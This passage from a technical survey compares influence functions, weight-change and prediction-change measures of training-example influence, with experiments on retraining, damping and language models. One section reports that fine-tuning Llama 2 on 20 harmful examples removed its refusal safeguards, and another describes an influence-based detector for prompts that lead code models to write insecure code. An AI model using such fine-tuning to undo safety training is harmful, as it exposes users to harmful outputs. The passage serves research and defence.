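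A method that estimates one change well may not estimate the other well. For the convolutional network trained from scratch without weight decay, influence functions estimated prediction change much better than weight change. For ResNet-50 with weight decay, both methods estimated weight change well but prediction change only moderately well.

This can happen when the eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix $F$ differ greatly. Suppose $F$ has eigenvalue 1 in a sensitive direction and 0.0001 in an insensitive one, and the true weight change is 0.1 in the sensitive direction and 1 in the insensitive one. Estimating the sensitive component as 0.3 makes the squared weight change only 8% too large, but makes the prediction change about nine times its true value. Estimating the insensitive component as 3 instead makes the prediction change 8% too large and the squared weight change about nine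 times its true value.

The correlations compare squared lengths, so an estimate could score 1 even if every estimated weight change pointed in the wrong direction or was ten times too long.

### What influence functions estimate in deep networks

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, compared influence estimates of the change in test loss with actual leave-one-out retraining. The correlation was 0.999 for logistic regression but only 0.03 for a small neural network. They traced the discrepancy to five sources:

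- **Starting point.** Retraining starts from the initial weights, while the influence function describes a small move from the trained ones.
- **Damping.** The constant that practitioners add to the Hessian's diagonal changes the answer.
- **Unfinished training.** If training stopped early, continuing without the example also improves the fit to all the other examples.
- **Linearisation.** The influence function is a first-order estimate.
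- **Solver.** Software only approximates the product of the inverse Hessian and the gradient.

The first three accounted for most of the discrepancy in every neural network they tested. Bae and colleagues regard these as differences between two questions and not as errors. They define the question that influence functions do answer as the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Starting from the trained weights $w$, it is the $\theta$ that minimises

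$$\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_j D_j\big(f_\theta(x_j),\,f_w(x_j)\big)}_{\text{penalty on changed predictions}} \;-\; \frac1n L_i(\theta) \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\|\theta-w\|^2}_{\text{penalty on changed weights}} .$$

The middle term pushes up the loss on example $i$, while the two penalties keep the network's other predictions and its weights close to what they were. $D_j$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss at the new output lies above its tangent at the old one. For the squared loss, $D_j$ is half the squared change in the output, so the prediction penalty equals F-SI with $\sigma = 1$ and the training inputs as the evaluation distribution. For cross-entropy, it is the KL divergence from the old label probabilities to the new ones.

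For a small change $\Delta\theta = \theta - w$, the prediction penalty is about $\frac12\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$, with $F$ computed on the training inputs. Replacing $L_i$ with its first-order expansion and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$F\,\Delta\theta - \frac1n g_i + \alpha\,\Delta\theta = 0, \qquad\text{hence}\qquad \Delta\theta = \frac1n\,(F+\alpha I)^{-1} g_i .$$

This is the influence function with $F$ in place of the Hessian and $\alpha$ as the damping constant, so the damping constant is the strength of the penalty on changing the weights.

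Example A in the eleven-example regression shows how the starting point alone can change the result. The trained model has $w_2 = 1$ and fits A perfectly. In the PBRF objective, the reward for a higher loss on A exactly cancels the penalty for changing the prediction at A's input, so the weight penalty keeps $w_2$ at 1. Continuing to train without A also leaves $w_2$ at 1, whereas retraining from zero without A gives $w_2 = 0$. The influence estimate of zero is therefore correct for an edit to the existing model but not for retraining from zero.

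On handwritten digits, Bae and colleagues found that the Pearson correlation between influence estimates and the PBRF ranged from 0.81 to 0.99 across five kinds of network. The correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining from the initial weights ranged from −0.55 to 0.45. They removed only 20 examples per network, so a few outliers could strongly affect these correlations. For LeNet, the Pearson correlation with the PBRF was 0.93, but the rank correlation was only 0.52.

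### How damping affects the two estimates

Damping shrinks the estimated weight change most in directions where the predictions are insensitive to the weights. Along an eigenvector of $F$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_j$, the estimated weight change is the gradient's component divided by $n(\lambda_j+\alpha)$. With the same eigenvalues as before, 1 and 0.0001, and gradient components of 1 and 0.01, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.01 reduces the estimated squared weight change by a factor of about 5,000, but the estimated prediction change only by a factor of two. The estimated weight change can therefore depend more on the damping than on the example.

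Bae and colleagues found that stronger damping reduces the linearisation and solver errors but moves the estimate further from retraining. Damping can also distort comparisons between methods. Koh and Liang had found one solver more accurate than another, but Bae and colleagues traced the difference to the damping the software used for each. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) reports that agreement with retraining often rises and then falls as damping increases, and proposes a way to choose the damping without retraining.

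Bayesian methods also require choosing a damping constant. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* samples weights from a posterior that it confines near the trained weights. To leading order, the result is the damped influence function, with the strength of the confinement as the damping constant.

### Influence that fades during training

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, object that the analysis of Bae and colleagues depends on convexity. They show that the basic formula doesn't need it. If the Hessian has an inverse, a slightly altered loss has a stationary point near the original one, and the influence function approximates that point, but retraining is not guaranteed to end there. The objection applies less to the experiments of Bae and colleagues, who found the PBRF by direct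 optimisation. The definition of the PBRF doesn't require the loss to be convex in the weights, only in the network's outputs, as the squared loss and cross-entropy are.

Their more serious objection concerns the path of training. Let $\delta_t$ be the derivative of the weights after $t$ steps with respect to extra emphasis on example $i$. Differentiating one step of gradient descent gives

$$\delta_{t+1} = (I - \eta H_t)\,\delta_t - \eta\,g_{i,t},$$

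where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss on the current batch and $g_{i,t}$ is the example's gradient at that step. If the weights sit at a minimum and every batch contains the whole dataset, $\delta_t$ settles at $-H^{-1}g_i$, the ordinary influence function. TracIn, a popular method that adds up products of gradients from several points in training, omits the Hessian term. It therefore ignores how one step alters the effect of the next.

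Each step of size $\eta$ multiplies the existing effect by $1-\eta h$ in a direction with curvature $h$. Where the loss curves downward, $h$ is negative, so this factor is above 1 and the effect grows. Schioppa and colleagues measured a curvature of about −5 in one direction for a ResNet. With a step size of 0.01, a thousand steps at that curvature would multiply the effect by about $10^{21}$, and a first-order estimate would fail long before then.

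Schioppa and colleagues tested this by training BERT on text and a ResNet on images, with the batches in a fixed order, and slightly changing how much some examples counted in the loss. The distance between the weights of the networks trained with and without this change grew roughly exponentially with the sum of the learning rates. Networks with different weights can still make similar predictions, so they also checked test losses. For BERT, influence scores predicted the changes in test loss well for the first few steps, but the correlation soon fell to around zero. For the ResNet, the correlation was never as high, and it also declined. They conclude that influence functions can predict the effect of a limited number of fine-tuning steps but not of retraining from scratch.

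### Differentiating through the whole of training

Later results suggest this conclusion is too general. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) computed the derivative exactly through every training step, with the seed and batch order fixed. They removed random 1% subsets of the training data, retrained, and compared the predicted test losses with the actual ones. The rank correlation was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model, where earlier methods did no better than chance, and 0.96 for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, where earlier methods reached 0.25. The comparison somewhat favours MAGIC, because the earlier methods predict the average over many seeds and the test used one. But the correlation of 0.97 shows that first-order estimates can stay accurate after full retraining.

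The method requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the emphasis on an example must not change the derivative much. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, but small modifications often fix this. Numerical problems can remain. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that the quantity MAGIC carries through the steps overflows over a full run, which is expected if effects grow exponentially. The paper's retraining checks therefore resume from a stored optimiser state.

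Each output also needs its own derivative, which takes about as much compute as a training run. Computing F-SI from 1,000 test images with ten outputs each would require 10,000 derivatives, while retraining would require only 1,000 extra runs for a dataset of 1,000 training examples. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) extends the approach to a matrix of training examples and test queries.

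### Estimates for language models

Most work on language models still uses approximate influence functions, usually one layer at a time. EK-FAC, which Grosse and colleagues used for their 52-billion-parameter model, approximates each layer's block of $F$ from two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the two matrices together have about 34 million entries, compared with 280 trillion in the full block. TRAK saves memory by projecting gradients onto random directions, much as Harutyunyan and colleagues did with Jacobians. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses one-bit projections for the same purpose.

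Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that the tokens a model has learned best contribute almost nothing to the score, because their gradients are so short. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of $p$, the cross-entropy gradient is $1-p$ times the gradient of the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. At $p = 0.99$ it is a hundredth as long. Example A scored zero for the same reason, since the model fitted it perfectly. Using log-odds gradients instead improved the results of three methods by up to 4.9 times in a retraining test on factual knowledge.

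Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on invented facts, then checked whether the top-ranked documents were the ones that stated the relevant fact. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. Some of this decline may be correct for an estimate of leave-one-out change, since removing one of 50 documents leaves 49 that state the same fact.

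### Retraining on random subsets

Researchers now usually test influence estimates against retraining with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They draw many random subsets of the training data, often half of it at a time, and train a model on each subset. For every subset, they sum its examples' influence scores to predict the model's output on a test query. The LDS is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs across subsets, averaged over queries. *LoRIF* (2026) trained five small GPT-2 models on each of 100 subsets, a total of 500 training runs.

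Several models per subset are necessary because chance in training lowers the score. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, express the effect with a classical formula. If $q$ is the variance due to chance divided by the variance due to the choice of subset, and $R$ is the number of models per subset, then

$$\text{observed correlation} = \frac{\text{true correlation}}{\sqrt{1+q/R}} .$$

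They estimated $q$ at 3.43 for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 for GPT-2 on WikiText-2. On CIFAR-10, a perfect estimate of average behaviour would therefore score only about 0.47 with one model per subset and 0.77 with five. For GPT-2, the scores would be 0.85 and 0.96. A low score can reflect noise in the retraining more than a fault in the estimate, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues argued for leave-one-out tests. Vary and colleagues estimated $q$ from as few as two models per subset and corrected for it, which reproduced the usual five-model score with two to five times fewer training runs.

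A high LDS is only indirect evidence that the scores for single examples are accurate. Removing half the data changes the model far more than removing one example, and errors in individual scores can cancel when thousands of scores are added. The sum also leaves out interactions between examples, such as those between duplicates. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) tries to include them. Removing only the top-ranked examples tests the ranking more directly. The paper on one-bit projections does this by removing the training passages with the highest scores for 50 validation passages, retraining GPT-2, and measuring how well it predicts the validation passages, with random removal as a control.

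For models too large to retrain, *LoRIF* recommends the tail-patch score, which measures how much a further training step on the top-ranked examples improves the model's prediction. For most of the methods the paper tested, this score increased with the LDS. That comparison used small models, and the tail-patch score measures the short-term effect that Schioppa and colleagues think influence functions can predict. Both scores compare only outputs, so neither can show whether a method estimates weight change correctly.

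## What experiments show about which examples score high

Training examples that are mislabeled, unusual or from rare classes tend to have the most influence on a network. Researchers have found this both with functional sample information (F-SI), which measures information in the predictions, and with measures of information in the weights. Because the findings agree, they are little help in choosing between the two kinds of measure.

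### Mislabelled, unusual and rare examples

Harutyunyan and colleagues used F-SI in all their applications and computed it with linearised networks. To test whether F-SI could find mislabelled data, they added 10% label noise to three sets of 1,000 images: handwritten 4s and 9s, cats and dogs, and cassava plants with various diseases. The mislabelled images scored much higher on average than the correctly labelled ones. They had expected this because, to fit a wrong label, a network has to memorise features peculiar to that image.

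In the eleven-example regression, example B resembles a mislabelled example because it has the label 1 while nine examples with the same input have the label 0. Its F-SI and its smooth sample information (SI) are each 81 times the corresponding value for one of those nine. The ratios are equal because removing B or one of the nine changes only $w_1$, though by different amounts. Finding mislabelled examples of this kind therefore can't show that one measure is better than the other.

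Rare groups are a better test, because the two measures should favour them to different degrees. Harutyunyan and colleagues trained a network to tell pets from deer, using images of 4,000 deer, 4,000 dogs and 200 cats. Cats and dogs shared a label, yet the cat images had higher F-SI on average, so the scores could help reveal under-represented groups in a dataset.

A simple model suggests how SI might have behaved. Suppose each kind of animal had its own weight, equal to the mean label of its $m$ training examples. Removing one example would shift that mean by an amount proportional to $1/m$, so SI with equal noise would be proportional to $1/m^2$. F-SI is also multiplied by the animal's share of the evaluation inputs. If that share matches the training data, it is proportional to $m$, so F-SI would be proportional to $1/m$. With equally noisy labels, a typical cat would have 400 times the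 SI of a typical dog, but only 20 times its F-SI. Real networks use many of the same weights for cats and dogs, so both ratios would probably be smaller.

The choice of evaluation inputs also matters when comparing sources of data. In another experiment, half the training images were handwritten digits from MNIST and half were photographs of house numbers from SVHN. The house numbers had much higher F-SI, which Harutyunyan and colleagues attribute to their greater variety. But half the validation images were also house numbers, and the result could be different for a model that is used and evaluated only on handwritten digits.

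Similar patterns appeared with other kinds of data. Images that the researchers had altered slightly to fool a classifier scored higher on average than unaltered ones. Among 2,000 film reviews, the lowest-scoring reviews were often full of words that made the reviewer's opinion obvious, while the highest-scoring ones were more nuanced.

### Training without the low scorers

If low-scoring examples add little information, a network should do almost as well without them. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested this on the handwritten 4s and 9s by removing increasing shares of the training set and retraining. Removing the lowest-scoring examples had little effect on test accuracy, while removing the highest-scoring ones reduced it the most.

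Once more than 80% of the images had been removed, the order reversed, and removing the lowest scorers did more damage than removing the highest. Removing the lowest scorers had left only a few unusual images, some of them outliers, whereas removing the highest scorers left typical 4s and 9s. A typical image has a low score because many similar images remain when it is left out, which is no longer true once most of them are gone. Recalculating the scores after every 5% of removals greatly improved accuracy when many images were missing.

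### How stable the scores are

Harutyunyan and colleagues compared F-SI scores for 1,000 images of cats and dogs across four pretrained architectures. The correlations ranged from 0.23 (ResNet-18 and ResNet-34) to 0.45 (ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121). When they kept ResNet-18 and changed only the random initial weights of its final layer, the correlation was about 0.36. The length of training affected the scores much less. The lowest correlation between any two training lengths they compared was 0.79, between scores after 250 epochs and scores at convergence.

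Scores from ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 had a correlation of 0.37, about the same as scores from two ResNet-18 models with different initial final layers. Different architectures also start with different final layers, so much of their disagreement may come from this random starting point. If each score is the sum of a stable part and independent noise from the initial weights, averages over ten initialisations would have a correlation of about 0.85 with averages over ten others.

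Scores from a single initialisation are therefore weak evidence about any one image. They are more reliable for comparing groups, such as mislabelled and correctly labelled images, because much of the noise averages out. Scores computed with one network can also be useful for another. Harutyunyan and colleagues repeated the removal experiment using scores from a network with one hidden layer and measuring the accuracy of a network with two, and the results were almost identical.

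### The same pattern in the weights

Laplace Sample Information (LSI), which measures information in the weights, also gives high scores to mislabelled and unusual examples. Kaiser and colleagues changed the labels of 10% of the images in CIFAR-10 and in a collection of children's chest X-rays, and the mislabelled images had substantially higher LSI on average. In a version of CIFAR-10 with real human labelling errors, the wrong labels raised LSI less than random ones did, probably because people tend to confuse similar classes, such as dogs and deer, rather than dogs and aeroplanes.

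High scores also revealed errors that nobody had introduced deliberately. One high-scoring X-ray in the children's collection was of an adult woman, and one high-scoring image labeled as a radio showed a car.

Not every corrupted example scores high. Kaiser and colleagues replaced some film reviews with meaningless placeholder text and gave them random labels. These texts had intermediate LSI, lower than that of real reviews with the wrong label. They resembled one another, so each added little information beyond the others.

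Kaiser and colleagues also divided CIFAR-10 into thirds by LSI, keeping the classes balanced, and trained a separate ResNet-9 on each third. The middle third gave the best test accuracy, the lowest third was slightly worse, and the highest third was worst. The F-SI experiment seems to show the opposite, since a network without two-thirds of its data did better with the high scorers than with the low ones. However, the two experiments used different images, networks and loss functions as well as different measures. CIFAR-10 is a much harder task than telling 4s from 9s, so its highest-scoring third may contain more images that a small network can't learn from.

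### RelatIF

Barshan and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison. They noticed that ordinary influence functions often pick out the same few training examples for many different predictions. These examples tend to be outliers or mislabelled, with large gradients that affect the whole model. Barshan and colleagues therefore proposed RelatIF, which divides an example's effect on one prediction by its total effect on the model. They measured the total effect either by the change in weights or with the Fisher information matrix.

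Both versions follow from the same question: if the model as a whole may change only by a small amount $\delta$, which training example can affect the chosen prediction most? Changing the emphasis on example $i$ by $\epsilon$ changes the test loss by about $\epsilon\,g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1}g_i$ in absolute value, and moves the weights a distance of $\epsilon\,\|H^{-1}g_i\|$. If that distance can't exceed $\delta$, the largest possible $\epsilon$ is $\delta/\|H^{-1}g_i\|$. The largest possible effect on the test loss is therefore $\delta$ times the absolute value of

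$$\theta\text{-RelatIF} = \frac{g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1}g_i}{\|H^{-1}g_i\|} .$$

The second version limits the change in predictions instead. With $F$ in place of the Hessian, that change is $\epsilon$ times the square root of self-influence, and the score is

$$\ell\text{-RelatIF} = \frac{g_{\text{test}}^\top F^{-1}g_i}{\sqrt{g_i^\top F^{-1}g_i}} .$$

Apart from constants, the denominator of $\theta$-RelatIF estimates the square root of SI with equal noise in all directions. The denominator of $\ell$-RelatIF estimates the square root of F-SI on the training inputs, using the KL divergence between predictions.

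In principle, the two versions can rank examples very differently. Suppose $F$ has eigenvalues 1 and 0.0001. One example moves the weights by 1 in the sensitive direction (eigenvalue 1), and another moves them by 10 in the insensitive direction (eigenvalue 0.0001). $\theta$-RelatIF divides their effects on the chosen prediction by 1 and 10, while $\ell$-RelatIF divides them by 1 and 0.1. The second example's score relative to the first is therefore 100 times as large under $\ell$-RelatIF as under $\theta$-RelatIF.

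In practice, the two measures gave similar results. Barshan and colleagues found the five training examples that most helped each of 10,000 test predictions by a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and counted how many different examples appeared. They also trained a linear classifier on MNIST, removed the top-ranked example for each of 100 test images, and retrained with the same seed.

| Score | Different examples in the top 5 (CIFAR-10) | Mean probability of their labels (CIFAR-10) | Change in test loss (MNIST) | Length of weight change (MNIST) | Overall change in training losses (MNIST) |
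|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary influence | 4,869 | 0.51 | 0.0106 | 0.039 | 0.879 |
| $\theta$-RelatIF | 26,381 | 0.91 | 0.0084 | 0.004 | 0.080 |
| $\ell$-RelatIF | 26,550 | 0.92 | 0.0086 | 0.004 | 0.068 |

(For CIFAR-10, the text of the paper gives a single average of 26,430 for RelatIF. The last column is the square root of the summed squared changes in loss over the training set.)

A large number of different examples is not by itself evidence of good explanations, because choosing five of the 50,000 training images at random for each test image would produce about 31,600 different ones. The retraining results are more convincing. The examples that RelatIF chose had about four-fifths of the effect on the test loss but only about a tenth of the effect on the model as a whole. Removing the training image whose pixels were most similar to those of the test image changed the test loss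 by only 0.0048.

The explanations from $\theta$-RelatIF also looked more relevant. When a network that classified surnames by language labelled "Vasyukov" as Russian, ordinary influence returned names such as "Nasikan" and "Bakai", which the network had mistaken for Japanese, while $\theta$-RelatIF returned names such as "Gasyukov" and "Tzarakov". Barshan and colleagues did not test whether users find such explanations better, and they note that someone looking for bad data may prefer to see the outliers.

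These experiments support dividing by the total effect, but they do not show which way of measuring that effect is better. After retraining, $\ell$-RelatIF scored 0.475 and $\theta$-RelatIF scored 0.459 on the change in test loss per unit of weight change, the ratio that $\theta$-RelatIF aims to maximise. These scores differed by much less than their standard errors, which were about 0.23.

The two versions should agree here for three reasons. Doubling an example's gradient doubles both denominators, so both discount an outlier with a large gradient. Damping also brings them closer together, because both denominators become proportional to the length of the gradient when the damping is much larger than the curvature. Finally, the experiments computed the Fisher matrix from the training inputs, so they did not test the case where F-SI and SI should differ most, in which some training inputs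 are rare or absent when the model is in use.

### Safety behaviour and the size of the weight change

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, compared changes in a model's weights with changes in its behaviour. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a language model trained to refuse harmful requests, on three small datasets. One contained only benign examples, one only 20 harmful examples, and one mixed those 20 with 230 benign ones. They then measured how often each fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer to new harmful requests.

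The original model gave harmful answers to 0.24% of the requests, the benign version to 0.48%, the harmful version to 90.95% and the mixed version to 90.48%. The distances between their weights showed no such divide:

| Models compared | Difference in harmful answers (percentage points) | Distance between weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original and benign | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Original and harmful | 90.71 | 0.13 |
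| Original and mixed | 90.24 | 0.11 |
| Benign and harmful | 90.47 | 0.18 |
| Benign and mixed | 90.00 | 0.16 |
| Harmful and mixed | 0.47 | 0.16 |

Li and colleagues found that benign and harmful fine-tuning moved the weights equally far, but only the harmful data removed the model's safeguards. The weights of the models trained on harmful and mixed data were further from each other than either was from the original, yet the two models gave harmful answers almost equally often. The weights also kept moving after the model's performance had stabilised. They conclude that this mismatch between weight change and behaviour is the most fundamental reason influence functions fail on language models.

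The results are evidence against using the raw length of the weight change to measure influence, and so against SI with equal noise. They do not apply in the same way to influence functions, which multiply the weight change by the gradient of a test loss. Li and colleagues write that a larger influence score means a larger weight change, but the score also depends on the angle between the weight change and the gradient. A weight change of length 0.13 gives a high score if it points along the gradient and zero if it is at right angles to it.

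The distances suggest that the direction of the weight change matters. The original model is 0.13 from both the benign and harmful models, which are 0.18 apart. If these are distances between whole weight vectors, the two kinds of fine-tuning moved the weights in almost perpendicular directions, about 88 degrees apart. But the same calculation gives about 83 degrees between the harmful and mixed models, which behaved alike, so the overall angle is no better a guide to behaviour than the length. A small shared component in a direction that affects refusals could explain the similar behaviour, and a Fisher matrix computed on harmful requests would give such a direction a large eigenvalue. This explanation is only plausible, because there are just four models and each distance is uncertain by up to 0.02.

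Influence functions did badly in other tests by Li and colleagues. When harmful examples made up 8% of the fine-tuning data, three influence methods identified them as the source of Llama's harmful answers in at most 7.3% of cases. A simpler method, which compares the model's internal representations of the training and test texts, succeeded in 97.7%. Because the data contained 20 similar harmful examples, this test does not directly measure leave-one-out influence. But models fine-tuned only on examples the simpler method selected also did better on two of three other tasks, and about equally well on the third.

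The length of the weight change can't explain these failures, because the scores also depend on its direction. Large gradients from irrelevant examples may be part of the problem, as they were for Barshan and colleagues. Li and colleagues tested influence scores without a correction like RelatIF's, so their results don't rule this out.

They also blame damping, arguing that when the Hessian has low rank, its damped inverse is close to a multiple of the identity matrix and so hardly alters the comparison of gradients. That is true in directions where the curvature is much smaller than the damping constant, but not in the few directions with high curvature, which are often the ones that matter most for predictions. For example, with a curvature of 10 and a damping constant of 0.1, the correct damped inverse is about 0.099, while their approximation gives 10.

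### Weight change as an alarm

The length of the weight change is sometimes a useful signal. *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (Quinzan, Munir and colleagues, 2026) uses it to detect prompts that lead a language model to write insecure code. The model responds to each prompt in a batch, and the method estimates how far the weights would move if training gave that response slightly more emphasis. This distance is proportional to $\|H^{-1}g\|$. A statistical test compares the distances for the batch with those for a set of benign prompts.

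They tested the method on three code-writing models with three to seven billion weights. Its AUROC, the probability that a contaminated batch scores higher than a clean one, was 0.98 at best, and only when a moderate to high share of the prompts were malicious. Chance would be 0.5. The three conventional code-analysis tools used for comparison gave inconsistent results, and in several cases they tended to score clean batches higher than contaminated ones.

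A large weight change can mean that the model could fit the response only by departing from its usual predictions, which is how Quinzan and colleagues interpret it. But the weights can also move a long way in directions that barely affect those predictions.

Another interpretation starts from the fact that the model generates the responses itself. If it samples them from its own probabilities, the average of $gg^\top$ over responses to a prompt $x$ is the Fisher matrix $F_x$ for that prompt alone. The mean squared length of the estimated weight change is then

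$$\mathbb{E}\,\|H^{-1}g\|^2 = \mathrm{tr}\big(H^{-1}F_x H^{-1}\big) .$$

This number is large when responses to the prompt depend on weights that ordinary code does little to determine. The method would then detect unfamiliar requests rather than insecure code specifically, and it might also flag harmless prompts on unusual subjects. The benign reference set therefore needs to cover the full range of legitimate requests.

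### Relative influence and grammar

A language model can learn a grammatical rule even if its training text contains few or no direct examples. To find out which other sentences a model learns such rules from, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used a score of the same form as $\ell$-RelatIF. They trained five small language models, with about 67 million weights each, on roughly 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they scored every training sentence by how much it supported the model's preference for correct sentences over similar incorrect ones.

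They then set aside the sentences that contained the phenomenon, removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences among the rest, and retrained each model with the same initial weights and data order. For all 15 phenomena in all five models, accuracy on new test sentences fell further than it did after removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

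Removing sentences that shared many words with the test sentences lowered accuracy less than removing the high-scoring sentences did, so the scores were not just measuring word overlap. Removing the high-scoring sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on other phenomena by only 0.3. The high-scoring sentences also partly matched the phenomenon's grammatical structure at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random sentences.

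Dai and colleagues checked the scores by retraining, which gives much stronger evidence than a list of plausible examples. But they tested large groups of sentences rather than single ones, and their control groups do not show how much of the success comes from the Fisher denominator. Ordinary influence or $\theta$-RelatIF might have selected sentences that mattered as much.

### The missing comparison

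A fair test would compute SI and F-SI for the same examples in the same trained networks, then use both for the same task, such as finding mislabelled images, choosing which data to remove, or predicting which removals will change the model's behaviour in deployment. Both scores should come from actual retraining. Otherwise, a difference between them could reflect how well a method estimates each change, as might be the case for the weak correlation Kaiser and colleagues found between LSI and the 2021 measure.

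The test should also vary the smoothing covariance for SI and the evaluation distribution for F-SI. In the pets and deer experiment, researchers could calculate F-SI once with cats as common as in training and once with no cats. F-SI should fall for the cat images in the second case, while SI would stay the same. Retraining without groups of high-scoring examples would show which measure better predicts the errors in each case.

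Harutyunyan and colleagues retrained networks to check their estimates of the change in weights and the change in predictions. They reported how well each change agreed with its estimates, but not how well the two changes agreed with each other, although they already had much of the data needed for that comparison.
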